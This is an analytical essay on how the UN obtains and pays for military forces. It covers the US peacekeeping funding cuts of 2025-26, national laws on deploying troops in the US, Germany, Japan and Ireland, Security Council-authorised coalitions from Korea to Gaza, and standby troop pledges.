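
President Trump's budget request for 2026 would have ended all American funding for UN peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025). A law of July 2025 also cancelled money that Congress had already approved for some UN accounts. In October 2025 UN officials announced that they would cut about a quarter of the troops and police in nine missions, or 13,000 to 14,000 people. Thousands have since gone home, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *UN Peace Operations Review May Struggle to Deliver for Africa* (2026), including 1,550 soldiers who left the Congo for lack of cash.

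The Assembly then cut the budget itself. The UN describes the $5.1 billion for 2026/27 as a 10 per cent cut, but it is only about 5 per cent below the $5.38 billion the Assembly approved a year earlier (Mishra, 2025, *General Assembly approves $5.4 billion UN peacekeeping budget for 2025-2026*). The UN probably measured the cut from a total that included a support office for Haiti, which the Council created in September 2025 at an estimated cost of $300 million up to the following June.

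The United States resumed some payments in 2026, paying $160 million in February, according to the Associated Press report *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (The Pioneer, 2026). *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that it paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping in September. The peacekeeping money was intended for specific missions. In August, the State Department had told Congress that it planned to spend $125 million on the operations in Haiti and the Congo. By choosing which missions to pay for, the United States can favour some operations over others without a Council vote.

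Members' peacekeeping debts still grew, from $3.6 billion in mid-October 2025, according to the United Nations, to $4.1 billion a year later, according to Bhardwaj (2026) in *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion*. The United States owed roughly 70 percent of the later sum, plus $1.31 billion to the regular budget.

China, the second-largest payer, tends to pay late. In June its delegate called on the largest contributor to pay in full, but on 18 August China was not among the 129 members that had fully paid their regular dues for the year, according to *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*, a Reuters report on KSL. Russia's delegate complained that sanctions could block bank transfers to the UN.

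The United States could now lose its General Assembly vote, the penalty it tried to impose on the Soviet Union. In August, before the September payments, former UN official Eugene Chen told Reuters that this would probably happen in January 2027 unless the country paid more. Schaefer (2026), in testimony to the House of Representatives, put American assessments for 2026 at about $2.2 billion. At that level, the threshold of two years' assessments would be $4.4 billion, slightly more than the $4.26 billion the country owed at the end of September.

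Americans who favour withholding argue that the Assembly's voting system leaves the United States little other leverage. Schaefer points out that the United States is charged more for the two budgets than 184 other countries combined, while the members that pay least each owe under $40,000 and have the same vote. The concessions of 2000 support this argument, and perhaps so does the 2026 budget, which the American delegate welcomed as a significant restructuring.

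The United States can veto any mission it thinks wasteful, but in December 2025 it voted to renew the Congo mission when the UN could not afford to keep the soldiers already there. The Council set the mission's tasks as if the money would arrive, and the peacekeepers had to attempt them with fewer people.

### Whether money or troops has mattered more

The cuts since 2025 are the best evidence that a lack of money limits UN operations. Governments had supplied the soldiers, who left because the UN could not pay for them. A major funder is also hard to replace. India filled the gap when other governments withdrew their contingents from the Congo, but no government has offered to take over a quarter of the peacekeeping budget.

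Other operations had funding but not enough troops. In 2007 the Council authorised a joint force of about 26,000 soldiers and police with the African Union for Darfur, in western Sudan, and the Assembly approved $1.28 billion for its first year. The force began work at the end of that year with about 9,000 people. Commanders needed 24 military helicopters, but no government supplied any for two years. Sudan made the shortages worse by rejecting some of the units that were offered. In Bosnia in 1993, UN commanders estimated that they needed about 34,000 more troops to protect six "safe areas" for civilians. The Council approved a lighter option of 7,600, and governments took about a year to provide them.

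Lack of money has mostly limited how many peacekeepers the UN could keep in the field and for how long. Armed enforcement has been limited more by governments' reluctance to risk their soldiers, which has also restricted what peacekeepers could do. The peacekeeping budget is less than 0.2 per cent of what governments spent on their armed forces in 2024, and the permanent members could easily have paid for an Article 43 force if they had wanted one.

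With a standing force, the UN would no longer need to request troops from governments for each operation, but it would have to pay its soldiers every month, even in years when the Security Council gave them no missions. A large contributor that stopped paying could then weaken the force before a crisis began.

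## National laws on placing troops under UN command

A government that wants to send soldiers to the UN may need its parliament's permission. The Charter's drafters allowed for this by making Article 43 agreements subject to ratification under each state's constitution, which mattered most to the Americans. The US Senate had voted against joining the League of Nations in 1919 and 1920, partly because senators feared that the League could commit American troops without a vote of Congress.

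No state has ever concluded an agreement under Article 43 of the UN Charter to make troops available to the Security Council, so no parliament has voted on one. Countries instead made their own rules for deciding whether to contribute troops to each operation.

### The American bargain of 1945

Section 6 of the *United Nations Participation Act of 1945*, which the U.S. Congress passed that December, applied the Article 43 scheme to the United States. The president may negotiate an agreement with the Security Council to supply forces, but Congress must approve it. Once Congress has approved it, the president "shall not be deemed to require the authorization of the Congress" to supply those forces when the Council calls for them under Article 42, according to the text on the US government's govinfo site. Senator Burton Wheeler proposed an amendment requiring Congress to vote before each use,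 but the Senate rejected it by 65 votes to 9.

The section does not authorize the president to supply anything beyond what the approved agreement lists. Scheffer, who was advising the American ambassador to the UN when he wrote in 1995, describes this as a bargain between Congress and the president. If Congress had approved 20,000 soldiers, for example, the president could have used them in UN "police actions" without asking again, but would have needed its approval for a larger force or a war.

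No president has submitted an agreement, so section 6 has never applied. When President Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950, he relied on his powers as commander-in-chief and on the Council's resolutions, and did not ask Congress to authorise the war. Critics objected that section 6 would be pointless if a president needed approval to lend the UN a fixed number of soldiers but could send an unlimited number without an agreement. Truman's defenders could answer that the section only withholds authority and does not forbid a president to use constitutional powers. The courts have never settled the question.

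### Somalia and the directive of 1994

In May 1993 a UN force took over from an American-led coalition in Somalia. Most of the Americans who stayed were logistics troops under the UN force commander, but a combat reserve remained under American control. The Rangers and special forces who arrived in August to hunt the militia leader Mohamed Farah Aidid were also under American control. On 3 October they raided a building in Mogadishu to seize two of his lieutenants. Somali fighters shot down two helicopters, and the battle killed eighteen American soldiers and hundreds of Somalis.

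American officers had planned and commanded the raid, and Malaysian and Pakistani soldiers from the UN force helped rescue the survivors. Many American politicians nevertheless blamed the UN. President Clinton announced that American troops would leave by 31 March 1994. Congress cut off most funding after that date and required American combat troops in Somalia to serve under American commanders.

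The administration was already reviewing its policy on peacekeeping. In May 1994, while the genocide in Rwanda was under way, it published the result, Presidential Decision Directive 25 (PDD-25). The directive distinguishes two kinds of authority:

- **Command** covers every aspect of a unit's operations and administration, and runs from the president down to the lowest American officer. The president never gives it up.
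- **Operational control** is the authority to assign tasks to American units for a set mission or period. The president may lend it to a foreign UN commander.

Suppose a Finnish general had an American battalion under his operational control. He could order it to patrol a particular road in the area the US president had approved, but he could not send it outside that area, split up its units, divide its supplies, or punish or promote its soldiers. If the American commander thought an order was illegal or outside the mission's mandate, and could not resolve this with the general, he could refer the order to his own superiors. The United States could also withdraw the battalion at any time.

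Much of this resembles the command articles that all five permanent members accepted in 1947. But those articles would have governed forces that states had bound themselves to supply, and the United States made no such promise in PDD-25. The directive ruled out both a standing UN army and setting aside particular American units for UN operations.

Officials considered an Article 43 agreement during the review and decided against one. Scheffer reports two of their reasons, that they wanted to "get peacekeeping right first" and that the Council had not yet opened negotiations with member states. The second reason is weak, since the United States sat on the Council and could have proposed negotiations. Scheffer also acknowledges that American military authorities, like those of other nations, tended to resist Article 43 because it might place their troops under UN command. In September 1994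 the United States gave the UN a list of support it might provide, such as airlift, communications and medical support, without naming any units.

From 1996, Congress withheld money from UN peacekeeping missions that would put Americans under a foreigner's command or operational control, unless the president's military advisers had recommended it and the president had passed the recommendation to Congress. The Helms-Biden law of 1999 offered to pay American arrears to the UN only if the UN had taken no official steps toward an Article 43 agreement, which Congress had authorised the president to negotiate in 1945. A 2002 law also made American participation in peacekeeping conditional on protection from prosecution by the International Criminal Court.

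In October 1995 Michael New, a US Army medic whose battalion was about to join a UN force in Macedonia, refused to wear the UN's blue beret and shoulder patch. A court-martial convicted him in January 1996 of disobeying a lawful order and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge. His lawyers argued that the deployment was illegal because Congress had not approved it as the 1945 Act required. The military judge treated that as a political question outside the court's power, and the appeal courts upheld the conviction. American soldiers must therefore obey an order to serve in UN insignia, but the case did not settle how far the Act limits the president.

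### Germany and Japan

Under West Germany's constitution of 1949, the armed forces may act outside national defence only where the text expressly permits it. For decades governments took this to rule out combat abroad. In the early 1990s the government let German crews fly on NATO surveillance aircraft over Bosnia, sent ships to the Adriatic to monitor the embargo, and sent about 1,700 soldiers to support the UN in Somalia. Opposition members of parliament challenged these deployments in the Federal Constitutional Court.

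Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on 12 July 1994 that the country could take part in UN operations, because the constitution lets it join a system of collective security and accept the duties that come with membership. But the government must obtain the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house, for each armed deployment, normally beforehand. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must then ask the Bundestag for consent and withdraw the troops if the Bundestag refuses. Under a 2005 law, the government's request must state the task, area, maximum number of soldiers, duration and cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and it can revoke its consent later.

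Japanese law restricts both when soldiers may join UN operations and what they may do there. The constitution of 1947 renounces war, and a law of June 1992 allowed participation in UN peacekeeping on five conditions. The parties to the conflict must have agreed to a ceasefire. They and the host state must consent to the operation and to Japan's part in it, and the operation must be impartial. If any of these conditions fails, Japan may withdraw. Its soldiers could use weapons only as far as necessary to protect lives, at first essentially their own. The law also suspended the tasks closest to fighting, such as patrolling a buffer zone, until 2001.

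A 2015 amendment let Japanese troops go to the aid of other UN personnel under attack. Japan gave this task to its engineers in South Sudan in late 2016, a few months after heavy fighting in the capital, Juba. The unit had described the fighting as combat in its daily logs, but ministers avoided the word because combat between the parties would have raised doubt about whether the ceasefire condition was still met. The engineers left South Sudan in May 2017, and the defence minister resigned that July after a scandal over the ministry's handling of the logs.

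### Ireland's triple lock

Irish law requires three approvals before the government may send more than twelve soldiers to an international force: a government decision, a vote of the Dáil (the lower house of parliament), and a mandate from either the UN Security Council or the General Assembly. *Defence (Amendment) Bill 2025*, a briefing for members of parliament (Sweeney, 2025), traces this "triple lock" to a law of 1960, the year Ireland sent troops to the Congo.

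The requirement for a UN mandate gives the Council's permanent members an indirect say over Irish deployments. In 1999 China vetoed an extension of the UN force in Macedonia. When the European Union sent a small force there in 2003, Ireland could not join because the operation had no UN mandate. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in 2026 that, much later, Ireland pulled out of Operation IRINI, an EU naval mission against arms smuggling in the Mediterranean, when the mission's Council mandate lapsed.

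Helen McEntee, the defence minister, argued in her *Seanad Statement by the Minister for Defence* that a veto, or even the threat of one, could "bind this country's hands". Opponents answered that the General Assembly can act when the Council cannot, and one speaker in a March 2025 debate in the Irish parliament therefore called the veto argument "a red herring" (Oireachtas, 2025). Their reply is legally sound but less convincing in practice, since the Assembly has created hardly any armed forces since the one for Suez. An Assembly resolution would not have helped much with IRINI either. It might have satisfied Irish law, but only the Council can authorise the boarding of foreign ships without their governments' consent.

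The government's June 2026 bill, the Oireachtas' *Defence (Amendment) Bill 2026* (2026), would remove the UN requirement. Approval from the EU or another regional body acting consistently with the UN Charter would be enough. The government could send up to fifty soldiers on its own, but a larger contingent would still need a Dáil vote. On 21 October the Dáil approved the bill in principle by 79 votes to 71 (Burne, *Dáil votes to abolish the Triple Lock by 79 votes to 71*, 2026).

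The government then met resistance on its own side. Willie O'Dea, a former defence minister from the governing party Fianna Fáil, proposed requiring the approval of the General Assembly but not of the Council (Loughlin, 2026, *Foreign affairs minister to consider amendment to triple lock legislation*). On 3 December the government instead promised that the bill would state explicitly that peace enforcement still needs UN approval (The Irish Times, 2026, *UN mandate will still be needed for Irish troops to be sent*). Twelve Fianna Fáil members then agreed to back the bill (McNally, 2026, *12 Fianna Fáil TDs to back triple lock bill*). Their support mattered because it had passed its October vote by only eight. The bill was still not law in early December.

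The government gives up little with this concession. Sweeney explains that under the Charter only the Council can authorise peace enforcement, so the promised clause repeats a limit already in international law. The bill would still affect peacekeeping with the host's consent, because Ireland could join an EU operation that a permanent member had prevented the Council from endorsing.

### Restrictions and calls home inside a mission

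A contingent arrives with instructions from its own government as well as from the UN. Its government may limit where it goes, whether it patrols at night or when it may open fire. Diplomats call these limits caveats. Some are in writing and known to the force commander, but he may discover others only when a unit declines an order. A contingent commander who doubts an order telephones his capital, and the UN commander has to wait or use another contingent's troops.

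On 2 July 1993 militiamen in Mogadishu, Somalia, ambushed Italian troops serving in the UN force, killed three of them and took over a checkpoint. The Italian commander, General Bruno Loi, wanted to negotiate for its return, while UN officials favoured force. The UN could not dismiss Loi, so Kofi Annan, then the head of UN peacekeeping, asked Italy to replace him, complaining that he took his orders from Rome. Italy refused, and later moved its troops out of the city. In 1994 a UN commission of inquiry found that the force commander did not effectively control several contingents, which kept seeking instructions from home before carrying out his orders.

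### Do the laws cause the shortage?

Some evidence suggests that national laws do limit troop contributions. Irish law kept Ireland out of Macedonia in 2003, when its government could otherwise have sent troops, and removed it from Operation IRINI. Laws can also outlast the opinion that produced them. Germany and Japan have no equivalent of the US United Nations Participation Act of 1945, and their soldiers cannot join a UN operation on the basis of a single vote held years earlier.

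Most of the record suggests that governments would have withheld troops even without such laws. A 1945 American law allowed the president to negotiate an Article 43 agreement to supply forces to the Security Council, but no president ever brought one to Congress. Congress restricted foreign command after the deaths in Mogadishu, when the Council had already gone nearly half a century without any such agreement. Britain had no law requiring a parliamentary vote and India left such decisions to its government, yet neither offered the UN an on-call force. When General Loi, the Italian commander in Somalia, consulted Rome, he was following his government's policy, and no special statute like Japan's required him to do so.

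Relaxing the rules has not brought the UN many more troops. After the 1994 ruling, German soldiers mostly served in NATO operations, although more than a thousand later joined the UN force in Mali. Japan widened its soldiers' powers in 2015 and withdrew its last unit from UN peacekeeping two years later. Ireland, which has one of the strictest laws, has had soldiers on UN operations continuously since 1958.

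The Bundestag's record is harder to interpret. It has approved every deployment a government has formally requested, which could mean either that the vote is no obstacle or that ministers do not ask when they expect to lose. In November 2001, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had to combine the vote on sending troops to join the American-led campaign against terrorism with a vote of confidence in his government, which he won by 336 to 326.

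The laws matter most for promises made in advance. A German chancellor can offer the UN a battalion today, but cannot guarantee that the Bundestag will approve its deployment next year. Parliaments could solve this by approving an Article 43 agreement and giving up their vote on each deployment, as Congress was prepared to do in 1945. In Germany, where the Federal Constitutional Court has ruled that the constitution requires the vote, this might take a constitutional amendment.

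## Security Council authorization of national coalitions

Governments that refused to keep troops on call for the UN have often been willing to fight with its permission. Since 1950 the Security Council has relied on that willingness instead of Article 43 agreements. It authorises force, and the states that want to use it supply the troops, choose the commander and pay most of the cost.

### How an authorisation works

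Resolution 678 of 29 November 1990, on Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, became the model for authorizing national coalitions. The Council had already determined on the day of the invasion that there was a breach of the peace, which met the requirement of Article 39.

Resolution 678 authorised "all necessary means" to free Kuwait. Later authorisations use the same phrase or "all necessary measures". Governments understand both phrases to include force, though neither contains the word. The United States had wanted plainer wording in 1990, but Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, preferred a euphemism because the war in Afghanistan had made the Soviet public wary of another war.

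The Council addressed "Member States co-operating with the Government of Kuwait" without naming them, and more recent resolutions address states that have notified the Secretary-General that they will take part. No state has to join, and as Levin points out, governments negotiate their contributions anew for each mission. A state with a large army usually takes the lead, plans the campaign and supplies the overall commander. The other states lend units to the commander on terms they settle with the lead state, and each keeps ultimate command of its own soldiers.

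After the vote, the Council's main means of control is a request for reports. Resolution 678 asked the coalition to keep it "regularly informed" but did not specify how often or in what detail.

### The legal basis

The Charter describes forces that states supply under treaty and has no article on states that volunteer them. The Council has mostly avoided specifying which article it is using. Its 1950 resolutions on Korea cite none, and those on Kuwait and Libya cite only Chapter VII as a whole. Levin finds the power to authorize coalitions in Articles 42 and 48 read together. Article 42 allows the Council to take military action, and Article 48 allows its decisions to be carried out "by all the Members of the United Nations or by some of them", so a few states may act for the rest.

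States have generally accepted the Council's practice of authorizing national coalitions, although lawyers still disagree about its exact legal source. The main objection is that Article 42 was meant to operate only with Article 43 forces, so the Council has been using a power it has not yet acquired. Article 106, the interim rule for the period before enough Article 43 agreements exist, gives this reading some support. But Article 42 contains no such condition, and the International Court of Justice found in 1962 that the Council could act without the agreements.

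A minority of scholars argue that coalitions really fight in collective self-defence, because the Council never decides which states take part. This could explain Korea and Kuwait, where one government had attacked another, but not Haiti in 1994 or Libya in 2011, where the Council authorised force over events inside a single country.

Article 48 also fits coalitions poorly because it concerns action that members "shall" take, whereas states are free not to join a coalition. The Council has used the article to let some states act but has never ordered an unwilling state into combat. Some lawyers add that the Council may delegate its powers only if it keeps overall control, which would require a clear aim, a time limit and meaningful reporting. The early authorisations would not meet these conditions.

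### Korea, 1950

On 27 June 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council over China's seat, the Council recommended that members help South Korea repel the North's invasion. In Resolution 84 of 7 July, adopted by seven votes with three abstentions, it asked contributors to place their troops under a unified command led by the United States, which would choose the commander and report to the Council. The force could fly the UN flag.

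The forces in Korea fought under the UN flag, but the UN did not control them. Fifteen other countries sent combat troops, but the United States supplied most of the foreign soldiers and made the main decisions. President Truman appointed General Douglas MacArthur as commander and dismissed him in April 1951 without a decision by the Council. Once the Soviet delegate returned, the Council could not have agreed on new instructions. When the allied armies crossed into North Korea in October 1950, they relied on a loosely worded recommendation from the General Assembly, and in January 1951 the Council took Korea off its agenda.

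The unified command still exists in South Korea, under an American general. In 1994 Boutros Boutros-Ghali told the North Korean government that only the United States could dissolve it, because the Council had recommended creating the command but had not made it a UN body.

### Kuwait, 1990–1991

Resolution 678 passed by twelve votes to two, with Cuba and Yemen against and China abstaining. It gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. The coalition began bombing on 17 January, and its ground offensive freed Kuwait in four days at the end of February. More than 500,000 of the coalition's soldiers were American. The American general Norman Schwarzkopf commanded the Western forces, and a Saudi prince commanded the Arab ones.

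The Gulf War cost the United States about $61 billion, of which other governments, chiefly Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Japan and Germany, repaid about $54 billion. It remains the strongest evidence that a coalition can reverse an invasion, the task the drafters of Article 43 had in mind. Yet Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar insisted that it was not a UN war, because the UN did not control the fighting.

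### Haiti, 1994

Haiti's army overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in September 1991, and sanctions failed to bring him back. On 31 July 1994 the Council determined that the situation threatened peace in the region and authorised a coalition to remove the military leaders. It had approved force to reverse a coup, although no country had invaded another, and it called the situation unique to limit its value as a precedent. Brazil and China abstained, and Mexico was among the Latin American governments that objected.

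On 18 September, with American paratroopers already in the air, a delegation led by former president Jimmy Carter persuaded the generals to step down. About 20,000 American troops landed unopposed from the next day, and Aristide returned in October. The following March the coalition handed over to a UN peacekeeping force, as the resolution had provided. The method worked especially neatly in Haiti because the United States had a stake in the outcome, with refugees sailing for Florida, but also wanted to leave.

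### Libya, 2011

In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's army was advancing on Benghazi, the centre of an uprising against him. Resolution 1973 authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and to enforce a ban on flights, and it ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten Council members voted for it, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

French, American and British forces attacked two days later, and NATO took over command on 31 March. The strikes saved Benghazi and continued for seven months. They hit command posts and Gaddafi's compound as well as the troops threatening towns. France also dropped weapons to the rebels. Western governments defended such supplies by noting that the resolution allowed measures to protect civilians "notwithstanding" the arms embargo imposed in February. In October NATO aircraft struck a convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing,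 and rebels captured and killed him.

Russia and China accused NATO of using a mandate to protect civilians to overthrow a government, as did South Africa, which had voted for the resolution. The American, British and French leaders had written in April that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. Their best defence is that civilians would have remained in danger as long as he could order attacks on them. That does not explain why the coalition did so little to pursue the African Union's ceasefire plan, although the rebels also rejected it. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the operation had drifted into regime change.

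In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on Syria that authorised no force, and Russia cited the Libya operation as a reason. Brazil proposed closer monitoring of how coalitions carry out their mandates, but the Council never adopted the idea.

### Two forces for Haiti, 2023–2026

Haiti's government asked for foreign troops in October 2022, when armed gangs were taking over the capital. For nine months no government would lead a force. Then Kenya offered a thousand police, and on 2 October 2023 the Council authorised a Multinational Security Support mission, with China and Russia abstaining. Kenya's High Court blocked the deployment in January 2024 until the two governments signed a policing agreement. The first officers reached Port-au-Prince on 25 June 2024, according to the Miami Herald, twenty months after Haiti's request.

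The mission was planned to have 2,500 personnel but had only about 1,000 in 2025. It depended on voluntary contributions for personnel, money and equipment, and Chatham House (2026) judges that it raised too little funding and too few troops. Its last contingent left on 27 April 2026.

The Council had authorised a replacement, the Gang Suppression Force, in September 2025. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Haiti* gives the force's maximum strength as 5,550, including 50 civilians. The new force, made up mostly of soldiers, may act independently of the Haitian police. Governments still pay for the troops through voluntary contributions, but a UN support office now provides logistics, so the UN's members as a whole bear part of the cost. According to an undated Miami Herald report, eighteen countries had promised personnel, and pledges to the trust fund totalled $151.3 million, of which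 $113.2 million had arrived.

Troops have again arrived more slowly than promised. The first units came in April 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). HaitiLibre's *Operational launch of the Gang Suppression Force* describes a ceremony on 8 October with six contributors: Guatemala, El Salvador, Chad, Mongolia, Jamaica and Sri Lanka. Dominican Republic Post's *RD dice que "en tres meses" fuerza antipandillas en Haití tendrá 5,500* (2026) quotes the Dominican foreign minister as saying that the force had 2,181 members in Haiti on 26 October. That is 40 per cent of its authorised size, about the same share as the Kenyan-led mission had reached. The minister expected full strength in about three months and said Bangladeshi troops were already on their way.

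In September 2026 the Council extended the mandate of the Gang Suppression Force in Haiti to 31 March 2027 by twelve votes to none (Xinhua, *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force*, 2026). China, Russia and Pakistan abstained because they questioned a response focused only on security, according to Europa Press' *El Consejo de Seguridad prorroga seis meses la misión contra las pandillas* (2026).

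### The Gaza force, 2025–2026

The Council authorised an International Stabilization Force for Gaza on 17 November 2025, five weeks after a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas. The resolution, printed in Middle East Eye's *Full text of the US resolution for Gaza approved by the UN*, departs from the usual formula. The Council determined that the situation "threatens the regional peace and the security of neighboring states" but did not mention Chapter VII. It authorised the force to use "all necessary measures" for tasks that include destroying military infrastructure and permanently disarming armed groups.

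The Council also delegated more control over the force than usual. The force operates under the "strategic guidance" of the Board of Peace, a new body chaired by President Trump, and its unified command must be acceptable to the board. The board reports to the Council every six months. Since an American general commands the force, the Council relies for information on a body led by the president of the country leading the force.

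China and Russia abstained. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025), China called the text vague about the structure and composition of the board and the force. Russia objected that enforcement tasks could make the force a party to the conflict, and claimed that no potential contributor had agreed to them. Hamas also rejected the resolution, arguing that these tasks would compromise the force's neutrality. The American delegate said that a vote against the resolution was "a vote to return to war".

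A year later the force had still not entered Gaza. On 3 December 2026 its commander, Major General Jasper Jeffers, announced that up to 500 troops could deploy within sixty days, starting with a temporary base in Rafah (Xinhua's *Gaza stabilization force to deploy 500 troops in 60 days, commander says* (2026)). Morocco, Kosovo and Albania have signed agreements to contribute. Four days before his announcement, Israel's security cabinet had approved a pilot deployment aimed at disarming Hamas. Jeffers gave no details of how or when his troops would disarm the group (Slayton's *US-led military coalition is deploying to Gaza, Army general says* (2026)).

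Xinhua attributes the delay to disputes that include Hamas's disarmament and Israel's withdrawal. Under the resolution, Israeli forces withdraw in stages tied to demilitarisation. In early December, they still held roughly 60 per cent of the territory. The authorisation expires on 31 December 2027, so if the first troops arrive in February, more than half of the authorised period will have passed.

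### The case for coalitions

Coalitions can deploy quickly when the lead state is ready. An Australian-led force landed in East Timor five days after the Council authorised it on 15 September 1999. French troops entered Rwanda the day after the Council authorised their operation in June 1994. In Somalia, a UN force due by October 1992 deployed late, and Scheffer argues that this compelled the United States to seek authority for its own coalition that December. American marines landed within a week of the vote.

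Lead states also have working headquarters, transport aircraft, intelligence and officers who have trained together, none of which the Military Staff Committee ever acquired. The governments that care about the result provide the money and soldiers. The United States did not need to persuade all the UN's other members to pay for the war over Kuwait, and no country that opposed the war had to send soldiers.

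These advantages come from the lead state's commitment, and the UN has sometimes been just as fast when governments were committed to its own operations. Scheffer notes that in 1973 it deployed 600 men to the Middle East within forty-eight hours. A coalition without a committed leader is no quicker than a peacekeeping mission. *US general outlines Gaza peacekeeping deployment of 500 troops* (Cornwell, 2026) reports that the United States commands the Gaza force but will not send American troops into Gaza. That refusal makes it harder to persuade other states to send theirs.

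### Where the method breaks

A Security Council authorisation does not create troops, so a mission depends on governments volunteering them. Haiti waited nine months for a government willing to lead a force and another eleven for the first police to arrive. In November 1996 the Council authorised a Canadian-led force to protect refugees in eastern Zaire, but governments lost interest when many of the refugees went home, and Canada ended the mission within weeks.

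The Council drafts mandates in broad terms because precise ones would lose votes. The coalition then interprets the mandate, and its lead state stretches it. In Libya, the states that had abstained could complain about NATO's interpretation, but they had no officer in the chain of command and could not stop the aircraft. Tighter wording would help only up to a point, since commanders must still decide what protecting a town requires.

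An authorisation with no expiry date lasts until the Council adopts another resolution to end it, which the lead state may be able to veto. Lawyers call this the "reverse veto". In March 2003 the United States and Britain argued that resolution 678, by then twelve years old, still permitted them to attack Iraq because Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire. France, Russia and China disagreed, but even with a majority on the Council they could not have cancelled the authorisation, because the United States and Britain could each have vetoed the attempt.

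| Coalition | Resolution | For, against, abstaining | End date in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | 84 | 7–0–3 | None |
| Kuwait, 1990 | 678 | 12–2–1 | None |
| Haiti, 1994 | 940 | 12–0–2 | None; the Council decides when to hand over to the UN |
| Libya, 2011 | 1973 | 10–0–5 | None |
| Haiti, 2023 | 2699 | 13–0–2 | After 12 months |
| Haiti, 2025 | 2793 | 12–0–3 | After 12 months |
| Gaza, 2025 | 2803 | 13–0–2 | 31 December 2027 |

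The Council ended the Libyan authorisation unanimously in October 2011, but only after Gaddafi was dead. Without an expiry date, a permanent member can keep an authorisation in force by vetoing its termination. Expiry dates are now common, and they let any permanent member end a mission by vetoing its renewal, however well it is going. The five powers argued over the same choice in 1947, when they could not agree whether troops should need the Council's permission to leave or to stay. The six-month extension for Haiti gives China and Russia another opportunity to bargain in March.

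Contributing to a coalition does not give a country a vote in the Council. Kenya was not on the Council when it agreed to lead the mission in Haiti. None of the six countries at the October ceremony was on it in 2026, nor were Morocco, Albania or Kosovo, which is not a UN member. Article 44 would give contributors a vote only on the use of forces they supplied under Article 43. They can still refuse to take part, leave or act on their own.

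El Salvador has used that freedom. In October 2026 gunmen attacked a vehicle on the edge of Port-au-Prince, and four Salvadoran members of the Gang Suppression Force disappeared. President Nayib Bukele sent more troops, who do not belong to the force. A Haitian Times survey from late November, reproduced in *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti* (Carroll, 2026), lists them as one of six separate forces fighting the gangs. The others are the UN-backed force, three Haitian bodies and a task force led by a private American contractor.

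## Forces pledged in advance to the UN and to regional bodies

An authorized coalition forms only after the Security Council has voted, and finding countries willing to join can then take months. Since the 1990s the UN, the European Union (EU) and the African Union have each tried to shorten that search by getting governments to pledge troops before a crisis begins. Governments have pledged troops readily but have not sent them in most emergencies.

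### How a standby pledge works

The UN Standby Arrangements System, which the Secretariat set up in the mid-1990s, was essentially a database. A government told the UN which units it might lend, what equipment they had, how much space they would take up in ships and aircraft, and how many days they needed to get ready. The units stayed in their own country and trained there to UN guidelines. When the Council created a peacekeeping operation, UN planners searched the database and approached governments with suitable units, and each government then decided whether to send them.

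These pledges are weak because the government must still agree to each deployment. If a government has listed an engineering company as ready in thirty days, planners know how many bulldozers the company owns and what kind of ship could carry them, which may save weeks of correspondence. But nobody knows in advance, including the government itself, whether it will agree to send the company, because that depends on where the war is, how many soldiers might die and what else its army is doing at the time.

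In a June 1995 briefing quoted by Scheffer, UN officials told governments that the pledges were "conditional offers", for use only in peacekeeping and never in enforcement. Scheffer's figures show that few states had gone beyond a general promise. Of the 44 that had said they would take part, 30 had supplied detailed lists of what they could offer, and 10 had added the technical data that planners needed to arrange transport. Only Jordan and Denmark had signed a memorandum with the UN setting out the legal details, and even they could still refuse a request.

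The offers were also unbalanced. According to Scheffer, American officials found that the UN had many possible sources of infantry but very few of specialised and expensive capabilities, such as long-range transport and communications.

By April 1999, 81 states had pledged up to 104,000 people, according to a news summary in Global Policy Forum's annotated guide *UN Standing Force*. Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked them to offer troops who could move faster, because the system was supposed to respond within sixty days. The guide also mentions early successes in Haiti and Angola, where the UN was sending peacekeepers after the main fighting had stopped.

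### The refusals over Rwanda and Zaire

In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Security Council voted to enlarge the small UN force there to 5,500 troops. Nineteen governments had standby commitments at the time, but Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali reported that none agreed to contribute.

The standby list failed again within months. More than a million Rwandans had fled to camps in eastern Zaire, where the organisers of the killing controlled much of daily life. The UN looked for troops to police the camps, but Scheffer writes that the countries on the list were unwilling to send any. The UN refugee agency eventually paid Zairian soldiers to do the work.

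The nineteen governments probably all refused for similar reasons. If each had had a one-in-five chance of agreeing and had decided independently, all nineteen would have refused only about once in seventy such crises. Rwandan soldiers had murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers in April 1994, and the battle in Mogadishu had taken place only months before. Adding governments to the list therefore provides less security than one might expect, because a danger that deters one government is likely to deter most of them.

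### The strategic reserve proposed in 1995

In a January 1995 supplement to *An Agenda for Peace*, Boutros-Ghali proposed a "rapid reaction force" that would serve as the Security Council's strategic reserve for peacekeeping emergencies. Several countries would each provide a unit of about battalion size, stationed at home and kept at high readiness. The units would train to the same standard, follow the same procedures, use compatible radios and exercise together regularly.

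These measures would have made the units better prepared and more used to one another, but the units would still have belonged to their governments. Boutros-Ghali wrote that the arrangement's value would depend on how sure the Council could be of getting the force in an emergency, but he did not propose a way to guarantee this. He admitted that the arrangement would be complicated and expensive, but thought the time had come to try it.

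The Council debated the idea on 18 and 19 January, and 23 states from outside the Council took part. Some governments agreed that only a dedicated force could guarantee troops on call. According to Scheffer, others liked the proposal because they hoped it would revive the Military Staff Committee and give them more control over UN operations, or because they wanted the General Assembly to direct the force. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Indonesia expressed doubts.

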